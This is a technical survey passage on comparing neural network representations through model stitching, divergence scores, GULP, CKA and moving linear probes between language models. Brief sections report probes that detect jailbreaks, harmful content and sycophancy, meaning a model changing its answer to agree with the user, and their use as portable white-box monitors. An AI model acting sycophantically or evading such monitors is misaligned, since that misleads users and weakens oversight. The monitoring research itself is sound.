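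That result is weaker than it sounds. At the last position, only the target's linear classifier remains, and an affine map followed by a linear classifier is another linear classifier. If the target's weights for the ten species are linearly independent, the stitching layer can produce any logits that a linear probe on the source could. The 88.4% therefore measures how well a linear probe can separate ten kinds of photograph, and has almost nothing to do with what the target learned about bird song. The noise experiment is stronger because its joins succeeded with several nonlinear blocks of the ImageNet network remaining after the stitching layer.

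Smith and colleagues suggest that joins succeed when the source's activations form a well-separated cluster for each class, regardless of what the clusters are based on. Spreading the noise more widely around each class vector reduced accuracy in a digit network only from 99.7% to 96.0%. They describe the stitching layer and the target together as "a complex but fixed probe". On this view, a stitched network, like a linear probe, shows whether the classes can be read from the source but not which features make them readable.

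The stitching layer can also improve performance by itself. Joining the digit network to itself raised its accuracy on the correlated images from 97.8% to 99.5%. Such gains can lead to contradictory rankings. Replacing the digit network's early layers with those of the colour-only network raised its accuracy to 99.9%, which would suggest that the colour-only network has the better representation. But the reverse replacement raised the colour-only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which would suggest the opposite.

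### The same case for the divergence score

The coloured digits also show how a divergence score could go wrong. The example below is a thought experiment, because Smith and colleagues did not train linear probes on these networks for this purpose.

Suppose a late layer of the colour network retains only the colour and a late layer of the digit network retains only the shape. We train a probe on each layer, using correlated images. Both probes learn to give the correct label a probability of 99% and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine labels. On new correlated images, their distributions are identical, so the divergence score is zero.

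When an image shows a 7 on the background colour that normally goes with 3, the colour network's probe gives 99% to "3" and the digit network's probe gives 99% to "7". The KL divergence is about 6.7 nats, as in the earlier example of two 99% accurate probes with different top labels.

The score is 6.7 nats if every held-out image has a conflict of this kind, and 0.067 nats if one in a hundred does. The networks and probes are the same in both cases, and only the images differ. A score near zero shows that the probes agree on the inputs it averages over. If two features always occur together in those inputs, the score cannot show which one each network uses.

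Adding conflicting images might not be enough to expose the difference. Early layers probably retain both colour and shape, whatever the network was trained to do. If colour is easier to read, both probes may learn to use it and so agree on the conflicting images too, even though the digit network's later layers rely on shape. Training the probes on images that also break the link between colour and shape would avoid this. If the colours were random and the label were the digit, a probe on a layer that holds only colour would perform at chance, while a probe on the digit network would still be accurate, so the score would be high.

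Nobody knows all the features that occur together in ordinary photographs. Datasets such as Stylized ImageNet remove one of these correlations, between texture and class, so comparing scores on ordinary and stylized images would be a reasonable first check.

In the example with correlated images, the divergence score is low and the join succeeds, as the score predicts. But both results depend only on how well each network separates the classes on those images. A strong correlation between scores and join success, like the one reported for KLAS, is therefore expected even if neither reveals differences in the underlying features. The correlation isn't independent evidence that low scores reflect shared information.

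### Testing what the networks ignore

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a remedy. They argue that ordinary stitching misses differences in what the networks ignore. A network that recognizes only colour produces the same activations for a red 0 and a plain red square, whereas a network that recognizes shape does not. The method uses such pairs of inputs to train the stitching layer:

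1. For each training image $x$, start with an image of random noise and adjust it for 200 steps, until the source's activations at the join are almost the same as for $x$. Call the result $x'$.
2. Train the stitching layer on these new images so that the joined network responds to each $x'$ as the intact target does.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary images.

The stitching layer receives almost the same activations for $x'$ as for $x$, but it must now reproduce the target's response to $x'$. If the target also responds similarly to both images, this amounts to ordinary stitching. If it doesn't, the stitching layer learns the wrong response and the joined network fails on ordinary images. For instance, if the source relies on colour, $x'$ might be a red blur. The stitching layer would learn to map the source's activations for red to the shape-based target's response to a blur, and the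 joined network would then misclassify a real red 0.

They call the requirement forward–backward compatibility. "Forward" refers to the usual condition that the target's later layers can use the mapped activations. "Backward" refers to tracing the source's activations back to all the inputs that produce them, not to swapping the source and target.

The method works only if the stitching layer learns from the target's responses, as it does in direct matching or when trained on the target's output probabilities. Athanasiadis and colleagues add a third option, functional latent alignment, which matches the target's activations at the join and at later layers up to the last one before the classifier. Training on the true labels doesn't work, because $x'$ has the same label as $x$ however the target responds to it.

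To score a join, they compare the joined network's output distribution $h$ with the intact target's distribution $g$ on each test image:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{g \cdot h}{\max(g \cdot g,\; h \cdot h)}.$$

This is 1 if the distributions are equal. For $g = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.4)$, it is 0.58/0.82, or 0.71.

In the main experiment, the target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The sources were the target itself, another ResNet-18 trained from a different random start, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network trained on images with added coloured pixels that indicated the class. The last network relied on the pixels so heavily that it was barely better than chance on normal CIFAR-10 images.

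With ordinary stitching, all four sources agreed closely with the target in the deeper layers, even the one that relied on the pixels. This happened however the stitching layer was fitted, including by direct matching. Direct matching therefore solves the problem of abnormal activations but not that of different features. With the new method, agreement for the pixel-based source soon fell to chance as the join moved deeper, and agreement fell faster for sources whose training differed more from the target's.

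A second experiment tested whether the stitching layer itself uses shortcuts. The source network was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the target on CIFAR-10, both without the coloured pixels, but the images used to train the stitching layer contained them. Ordinary stitching learned to use the pixels, while the new method greatly reduced this effect and often almost eliminated it.

Ordinary stitching mostly supported an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist small malicious changes to an image, are similar to normally trained ones. The new method showed clear differences between the two kinds of network and the highest agreement between pairs of adversarially trained networks. The main patterns also appeared in VGG-16, in two sizes of vision transformer and on higher-resolution images.

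The method is hard to validate because there is no known correct answer to how similar two networks are. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge this, and judge the method by whether its results match reasonable expectations. No single way of fitting the stitching layer was best for every network design. In one of the transformers, training the layer on the output probabilities failed even when the source and the target were the same network, although leaving the activations unchanged would have given perfect agreement. All the experiments used image classifiers.

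The artificial images may also make the test too strict. They start as noise and only have to match the source's activations, so many may look nothing like a photograph. Two networks can use the same features in photographs and still respond differently to such images, and the method would count that as a difference. Low agreement is stronger evidence that the networks use different features if they also disagree on natural images in which the usual features conflict.

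One could compute a divergence score on the same images without training stitching layers. The source's probe gives almost the same distribution for $x$ and $x'$, so if the score rises when $x'$ replaces $x$, the change must come from the target. Athanasiadis and colleagues did not try this, but they recalculated CKA on such images and found differences that ordinary CKA had missed.

### What a failed join establishes

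Balogh and Jelasity consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not functionally similar, reasoning that if such a permissive method cannot join the networks successfully, no other method will. This assumes that training finds the best available stitching layer. Csiszárik and colleagues had already warned that training can get stuck in a poor solution, so the accuracy of a joined network is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy.

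Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* how large the shortfall can be. They joined two large 24-layer vision transformers: DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. The task was to classify satellite images from the fMoW dataset, with both networks frozen.

Mai and colleagues fed DINOv2's activations into SigLIP 2 after the second layer. Training the stitching layer only on the labels (task loss matching) gave 25.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a linear probe on SigLIP 2 by itself. Accuracy reached 51.7% when they first trained the stitching layer to reproduce SigLIP 2's final features and then trained it on the labels. The networks, the position and the design of the stitching layer were unchanged, so the low accuracy was due to the training method rather than incompatible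 early layers. They attribute it to the many frozen layers between the stitching layer and the labels, which make it hard for training to find useful adjustments.

Direct matching brought the mapped activations very close to the target's own at the join, but the final features could still be far apart, especially when the join was early. Small errors may grow as they pass through the frozen layers. This bears on premise 5 because even a close match does not guarantee that the target's later layers will work properly on the mapped activations.

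A failed join therefore shows only that one training procedure did not find one kind of map. The case for incompatibility is stronger if several procedures and random starts fail while the same kind of stitching layer works between layers known to be compatible, such as a layer and itself. The case is strongest when the source lacks the information the target needs. If even a flexible classifier trained on the source's activations is much less accurate than the target, a stitching layer is unlikely to close the gap.

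### What a successful join establishes

A theorem in Almudévar and Ortega (2026), *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, states what a perfect join proves. Let $Z_1$ be the source's activations, $Z_2$ the target's and $Y$ the label. Suppose that the target's later layers make the best possible predictions from $Z_2$. Then some stitching layer, however complicated, lets the joined network match the target's loss if and only if

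$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

The left side is the information that $Z_2$ adds about the label once $Z_1$ is known. If it is zero, the source's layer contains all the information about the label that the target's layer does. A stitching layer cannot create information about the label, so a join can succeed only if the left side is zero.

This is compatible with the results on coloured digits. In the correlated images, colour determines the digit, so a layer that holds only colour has the same information about the label as a layer that holds shape. Premise 3 is therefore true if "the same information" means the same information about the label, as it does in the theorem, but false if it means the same features of the image. Even in the theorem's sense, it depends on the inputs. Once colours are random, colour carries no information about the digit, and the equation no longer holds.

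The theorem works in one direction only, so showing that two layers have the same information about the label requires a perfect join each way. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks and found that joins often worked much better in one direction than in the other. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output as a source of information about the label, because the layer itself maps one to the other, but the output can replace the input only if the layer has discarded nothing useful. KLAS only tests feeding smaller networks into larger ones, which is enough to build a joined network but not to conclude that the two layers are similar.

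How well a join works also depends on how detailed the labels are. Almudévar and Ortega joined networks trained on CIFAR-100's 100 classes, then scored the same activations on its 20 broader categories. With rare exceptions, the joins preserved at least as much of the target's accuracy on the broad categories as on the detailed classes. Two layers that seem interchangeable for telling vehicles from animals may not be for telling one kind of vehicle from another.

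They also found that layers nearly always joined well if their activations could be reconstructed almost perfectly from each other, but many layers joined accurately even when their activations could not be reconstructed well. Similar representations therefore almost always allow a good join but are not necessary for one.

In the argument from low divergence, a successful join with both halves frozen supports premise 5 for the kind of inputs tested. It supports premise 3 only if that premise is read as being about label information, and only from source to target. It supports premise 4 only if the mapped activations also resemble the target's own, which has to be measured separately, for example with the fitting error of direct matching or with Balogh and Jelasity's detectors.

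## Other comparisons based on linear readouts

Several other measures compare networks using linear readouts from frozen layers, without training a stitching layer. They differ from the divergence score in the tasks used for the readouts and in what they compare afterwards.

### GULP and all linear tasks

The divergence score can detect a difference between two layers only if that difference affects how well the chosen labels can be predicted. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) removed this limitation in *GULP* by considering every linear prediction task at once.

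Let $\phi(x)$ and $\psi(x)$ be the activations of two layers for input $x$, each centred and scaled to an average squared length of 1. A task is any function $\eta$ that gives every input a target number, with an average squared value of at most 1. For each task, ridge regression finds the weights that best predict the targets from a layer, subject to a penalty on large weights. For the first layer, these weights $\beta_\eta$ minimize

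$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\beta \cdot \phi(x) - \eta(x))^2\right] + \lambda \|\beta\|^2,$$

and the weights $\gamma_\eta$ for the second layer minimize the same expression with $\psi$ in place of $\phi$. The GULP distance is the largest difference between the two sets of predictions that any task can produce:

$$d_\lambda(\phi, \psi) = \sup_{\eta} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(\beta_\eta \cdot \phi(x) - \gamma_\eta \cdot \psi(x))^2\right]}.$$

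This definition comes with a guarantee that the divergence score lacks. If the distance is 0.1, ridge predictions from the two layers differ by at most 0.1 in root mean square on every such task, including tasks that nobody has thought of. Nobody has to supply labels or train a probe either, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a formula that needs only the covariance matrices $\Sigma_\phi$ and $\Sigma_\psi$ of the two layers and the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{\phi\psi}$ between them. With $R_\phi = (\Sigma_\phi + \lambda I)^{-1}$ and $R_\psi$ defined likewise,

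$$d_\lambda^2 = \mathrm{tr}(R_\phi \Sigma_\phi R_\phi \Sigma_\phi) + \mathrm{tr}(R_\psi \Sigma_\psi R_\psi \Sigma_\psi) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R_\phi \Sigma_{\phi\psi} R_\psi \Sigma_{\phi\psi}^{\top}).$$

In the earlier example of two networks that classify cats, dogs, cars and ships, the KL divergence was only 0.00045 nats, although the networks arranged the classes differently. GULP detects this difference. One possible task is to give cats and ships the value 1 and dogs and cars the value −1. With almost no penalty, a linear readout of network A does this perfectly, while the best readout of network B gives 0 for every image. If the task groups cats with cars instead, network B succeeds and network A fails.

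In the same example, the formula and the definition give different distances. Each of these two tasks produces a root-mean-square difference of 1 and no task produces more, so the distance is 1 by definition. The formula gives 1.41, the square root of 2, because it adds up the squared differences over a full set of uncorrelated tasks instead of taking the largest. Boix-Adserà and colleagues present the two as equal, but the formula generally gives a larger number. The guarantee still holds because the formula's result is never below the largest difference, but the guarantee is looser than necessary.

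The penalty λ determines how strongly stretching affects the distance. For any positive λ, the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection relates the two layers. As λ approaches zero, GULP becomes a form of canonical correlation and ignores every invertible linear map. As λ grows, GULP behaves more like CKA. The table shows these measures for the cats and ships and for an earlier example, in which four inputs lie at the corners of a square and one unit is scaled up tenfold.

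| Measure | One unit stretched tenfold | Classes rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence score (nats) | 0 | 0.00045 |
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| GULP formula, λ = 0.01 | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| GULP formula, λ = 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1.41 |

An affine stitching layer can undo the stretch but not the rearrangement. Of the measures in the table, GULP with a small λ separates the two cases best.

But a small λ has drawbacks. The proven upper bound on the estimation error from n inputs is proportional to $1/(\lambda^3\sqrt{n})$, so it grows quickly as λ shrinks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared networks trained on handwritten digits. With λ at 0.000001, the distances mostly reflected the rank of each network's activations, while at 0.01, networks of similar depth grouped together.

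The GULP paper also tests its distance on 37 networks trained on ImageNet. It assigns random numbers to 5,000 images, fits a ridge regression to predict them from each network's activations, and measures how much each pair of networks' predictions differ on other images. At every penalty λ tested, GULP with the same λ ranks the pairs by this difference more accurately than CKA or canonical correlation does. But the test favours GULP, because with random targets the expected squared difference is roughly proportional to what GULP computes.

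Like the divergence score, GULP compares networks only on the inputs it averages over, so it could miss the difference between colour and shape in the coloured digits.

### Readouts before any labels

A trained probe's output depends on its penalty and on when training stops. *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (Schütt, 2024) avoids training by comparing the predictions that linear readouts would make before being fitted to any labels.

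Let $X$ be a layer's activation table for n inputs. If the readout weights are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the readout's outputs for the n inputs are jointly normal, with a covariance proportional to $XX^{\top}$. After Schütt rescales this covariance and adds a share $a$ of noise, the distribution of outputs is

$$y \sim N\left(0,\ (1-a)\,\frac{n\,XX^{\top}}{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top})} + aI\right).$$

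The covariance between two inputs shows how the readout would generalize from one to the other. Suppose two inputs have identical activations and $a$ is 0.1. Their covariance is 0.9, so a readout fitted to the value 1 on the first input predicts 0.9 for the second. If their activations were equally long but at right angles, it would predict 0.

Schütt compares two layers by measuring the distance between their distributions, using either the total variation distance or the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence compares the layers' joint distributions of outputs over all inputs, not their label probabilities for one input at a time.

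The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well someone could guess which of the two layers one random readout came from, given its outputs. With a distance of $t$, the best strategy is right with probability $(1+t)/2$. For the cats and ships, with one image per class and $a = 0.1$, the distance is 0.71, so the best guess is right 86% of the time. Apart from the noise, every readout of network A gives cats and cars opposite values, while every readout of network B gives cats and ships opposite values.

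The formula depends on the activations only through $XX^{\top}$, the table of inner products between the activations for each pair of inputs. CKA uses the same table after centring the activations, so Schütt's measure links linear readouts to geometric similarity. Like CKA, it is therefore affected by stretching of the activations that a stitching layer could undo. Schütt found that, on networks trained on ImageNet, the measure broadly agreed with existing ones, was more stringent, and varied less between random samples of images.

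### Agreement on the chosen class

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, kept the labels and the trained probes but discarded the probabilities. Their decision-region similarity is the share of points at which two probes choose the same class:

$$\mathrm{DRS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k p_k(x) = \arg\max_k q_k(x)\right].$$

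Most points in $\mathcal{Q}$ are blends of training images rather than real images. Sharon and Dar pick three training images at random and lay a grid of 2,500 points over the plane through them in the space of all possible images. They do this for 500 planes, which gives 1.25 million points.

Only the top label counts, so overconfident probes and tiny probabilities, such as those on image B in the earlier worked example, have no effect.

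But like KL divergence, the measure doesn't correct for accuracy, and it is erratic near chance. If two probes each give almost equal probabilities to all labels, their KL divergence is close to zero, but their agreement could be high or low because tiny differences determine which label each ranks first.

Sharon and Dar compared the same layer at different points in one network's training, not layers of separately trained networks. Their formula can also be applied to separately trained networks, as long as the probes share their labels. The first layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 appeared to change little over 4,000 passes through the data when measured with CKA. Decision-region similarity varied much more, which suggests that the layer did change in ways that matter for the classes. Sharon and Dar acknowledge that probe training involves some randomness, so some of the variation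 may come from the probes.

### Checking the measures against known answers

These measures give different results for the same layers, so testing them requires cases where the right answer is known. Klabunde and colleagues built such cases for the ReSi benchmark, which runs 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

Two of its six tests use the networks' predictions as the standard. They take networks that differ only in their training seed and check whether greater similarity between the last hidden layers goes with a smaller difference in accuracy, or with a smaller difference in outputs. The other four tests use networks that Klabunde and colleagues deliberately made alike or different:

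- Label randomization: some groups of networks learned the true labels and others learned partly or fully random ones.
- Shortcuts: the groups saw training data with an added feature that revealed the label to different degrees.
- Augmentation: the groups trained on data altered to different degrees.
- Layer order: within one network, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

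In the first three of these, a good measure rates two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

The table shows some of the results for CKA, GULP and Jaccard similarity, which is based on how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both layers. The output and layer-order figures are rank correlations, and the shortcut figures measure how well the groups separate. The best possible value is 1 for every figure.

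| Test | Network | CKA | GULP | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output difference | GraphSAGE (graphs) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Output difference | BERT (text) | 0.48 | −0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output difference | ResNet-18 (images) | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Shortcuts | GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer order | GraphSAGE | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
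| Layer order | BERT | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Layer order | ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

No measure ranked first on all three types of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity, which researchers rarely use, ranked first on images. GULP ranked nineteenth on text, twelfth on images and twentieth on graphs.

Although GULP is built on predictions, it tracked differences in outputs poorly. In BERT, pairs of networks that were more similar under GULP tended to have outputs that differed more. This is probably because the outputs concern one task, while GULP covers all tasks. Two layers can differ greatly on tasks of no practical interest and still support nearly the same classification.

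The results are also relevant to Sanyal and colleagues' claim that KL divergence captures representational similarity. For ResNet-18, the highest correlation between any of the 24 measures and the difference in outputs was 0.45. Even at the last hidden layer, which is followed only by the classifier, similarity in geometry was only loosely related to similarity in outputs.

The divergence score is not among the 24 measures, all of which use activations without labels. The output test would be biased in its favor, because that test's standard is also a divergence between probability distributions computed from the same layer. The shortcut test would be harder, because its test inputs carry random shortcuts, so a probe that relies on the shortcut should disagree with one that relies on the real content.

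### Moving one probe to another model

The divergence score gives each network its own probe. A stricter test uses a single probe for both models:

1. Train a probe on a layer of model A with labelled inputs.
2. Run unlabelled inputs through both models and fit a linear map $M$ from B's activations to A's, as in direct matching.
3. Run A's probe on the mapped activations and compare it with a probe trained on B.

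The map $M$ and A's probe combine into one linear readout of B's activations. If A's probe has the weight vector $w$, its score for B's activations $h$ is $w \cdot Mh = (M^{\top}w) \cdot h$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests $M^{\top}w$ against B's own probe on examples held out from both.

Fitting the map doesn't use the labels, so the map cannot learn the task by itself, unlike a stitching layer trained on them. Successful transfer is therefore better evidence than successful stitching that a simple map relates the two layers, though only for the direction the probe reads. It doesn't show that B's later layers use that direction.

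Most of these experiments report the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Like decision-region similarity, the AUROC doesn't change if a probe is uniformly overconfident.

Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to other models without using labels from those models. They mapped only the part of each layer that the probes can detect. The last column shows the results of a control with random initialization.

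| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment probe worked almost as well in Mistral, a model from a different developer, as in the model it was trained on. In Mistral, the jailbreaking probe lost most of its advantage over guessing, although it worked well in the smaller Qwen model. Either Mistral represents jailbreaking less clearly or the map lost the relevant direction. Determining which would require training a probe on Mistral.

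The moved probes could also influence a model's output. Lee and Kondor had Mistral write eight answers to each of 461 prompts and used the probes to select one answer per prompt. Mistral's rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 73.8% to 58.4%.

In another experiment, Lee and Kondor trained eight probes, none of them for privacy violations, and then moved a privacy probe to Mistral as well. It scored 0.68 when moved through only the part of the layer that the eight probes read, and 0.93 when moved through a map between the complete activations. They treat the higher score as a risk, because someone deploying the privacy probe would have no evidence from the other eight that it could be trusted. The higher score also suggests that the two models have more in common than a few probes can reveal.

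### A wider test, and maps that fit too well

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments, covering all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. They fitted each map on 600 unlabelled sentences and allowed it only to rotate or reflect the activations. They moved logistic probes, the kind the divergence score uses, and mean-shift probes, whose weights are the average activation for positive examples minus the average for negative ones.

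| Task | Mean-shift probe trained on target | Moved mean-shift probe | Moved logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (true statements) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

To check that the probes weren't just relying on vocabulary, Alpman and Altun trained two text classifiers without using the models' activations. On a set of jailbreak prompts, both classifiers scored 0.76 and the moved probes scored 0.95. But retraining is usually better when labels are available. A moved probe matched one trained on about four labelled examples from the new model on XSTest, and about 57 on MATH-500.

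Comparing models with a shared probe or a divergence score requires each prompt to have the same label for every model. This doesn't hold for the sycophancy task, where the label records whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Chance-corrected agreement between the models' labels was only 0.26 on the prompts they shared, so a probe trained on one model's behaviour was partly predicting the wrong thing in another. A divergence score for such a task would mix differences in behaviour with differences in representation.

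On TruthfulQA, the probe that performed best on its original model did not transfer best to other models. Alpman and Altun gradually changed the probe from a form that corrects for correlations among units to the plain mean-shift. The last step reduced the AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on the others from 0.81 to 0.82. They attribute the advantage of mean-shift probes in transfer to how the alternatives treat directions with little variance. Logistic probes can put large weights on such directions, which helps on the original model but makes them less reliable on others.

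More flexible maps brought the two sets of activations closer together than a rotation did, but the probes then worked less well, even with 20,000 sentences. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the flexible maps shrinking some directions much more than others, which distorts the direction the probe needs. A good average fit between two layers is therefore not enough to predict whether a particular probe will transfer.

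The quality of the map also depends on the layer and the text. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps among five small models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-1.4B, without using probes. They mapped a text's activations from one model to another and checked whether the closest of 32 texts in the second model was the same text. The match was correct at the final layer 82% of the time on one set of texts and 85% on another, compared with 3% by chance. The correspondence was weakest in the middle layers, where joins usually happen, with correct matches only 56% to 67% of the time. A shared space built from rotations did better at the final layer (91% and 93%) but much worse in the middle. It also identified the right mathematical expression among ten only 30% of the time.

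### Transfer without a fitted map

If one model is a further-trained version of another, its units may still mean roughly the same thing, so one can try the same probe on both without a map between them. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* with a probe for the topic of news articles. The probe transferred better to a model given further reinforcement learning than to one fine-tuned on worked examples. Reinforcement learning also changed the geometry less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between each token's ten nearest neighbours before and after training was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.07 for fine-tuning. These models share a starting point, so the results don't show what happens between models trained separately.

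For separately trained models, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces the map with a shared set of examples called anchors. Each input is described by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. With 300 anchors, every model describes each input with 300 numbers in the same order, so a probe trained on one model's numbers can run on another's.

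On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, a probe for the correct answer scored 0.962 on its own model and 0.959 on average after being transferred to another. On TruthfulQA, the average score fell from 0.891 to 0.725 after transfer, which kept only 58% of the advantage over guessing. The correct answers were the same for every model, so disagreement about labels cannot explain the drop. The drop may still be partly due to the anchors, because Alpman and Altun found that rotations transferred probes between models better than this method did.

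### Why two good probes may not be interchangeable

Results on TruthfulQA show why a divergence score cannot replace a transfer test. On average, probes trained separately on each model did well, but probes trained on one model and applied to another did much worse. Training a new probe on each layer hides differences that matter when a single probe is reused.

Chan and colleagues prove the simplest case, in which B's activations are A's multiplied by an invertible matrix. A new probe on B can compensate exactly for the matrix, so the divergence score is zero. A's own probe, applied to B without a map, gives the same predictions on all possible activations only if the matrix leaves the probe's weight vector unchanged.

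A fitted map would solve that problem, but it can fail in other ways. With the coloured digits, A's layer might record only colour and B's only shape, and the score would still be close to zero. But if the map is fitted on a general collection of images in which colour and shape are unrelated, the best linear map sends every input to the same point, and A's probe does no better than chance.

Small errors in the map can also become large errors in the prediction. Suppose a unit in A is 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, and A's probe multiplies it by 50. The logit difference is then 5 or −5, which gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%. If the map reproduces this unit with a typical error of 0.3, because a few hundred sentences are too few to determine a map between thousands of units, the typical error in the logit difference is 15. With normally distributed errors, the moved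 probe is right only 63% of the time. A new probe on B might still be almost perfect, and the divergence score would then be low.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports a similar result for two small language models. Probes moved from the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia to the 160-million-parameter version worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on the ones about programming code and natural languages. Retraining the probes on the same features restored their performance, so the information was present but the old weights did not read it correctly.

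Conversely, a probe may transfer with a high AUROC between two layers whose divergence score is high, if the layers' own probes rank the inputs similarly but differ greatly in confidence. Anyone who has computed a divergence score already has the activations and the source's probe, so they need only a set of unlabelled inputs and one fitted map to test transfer.
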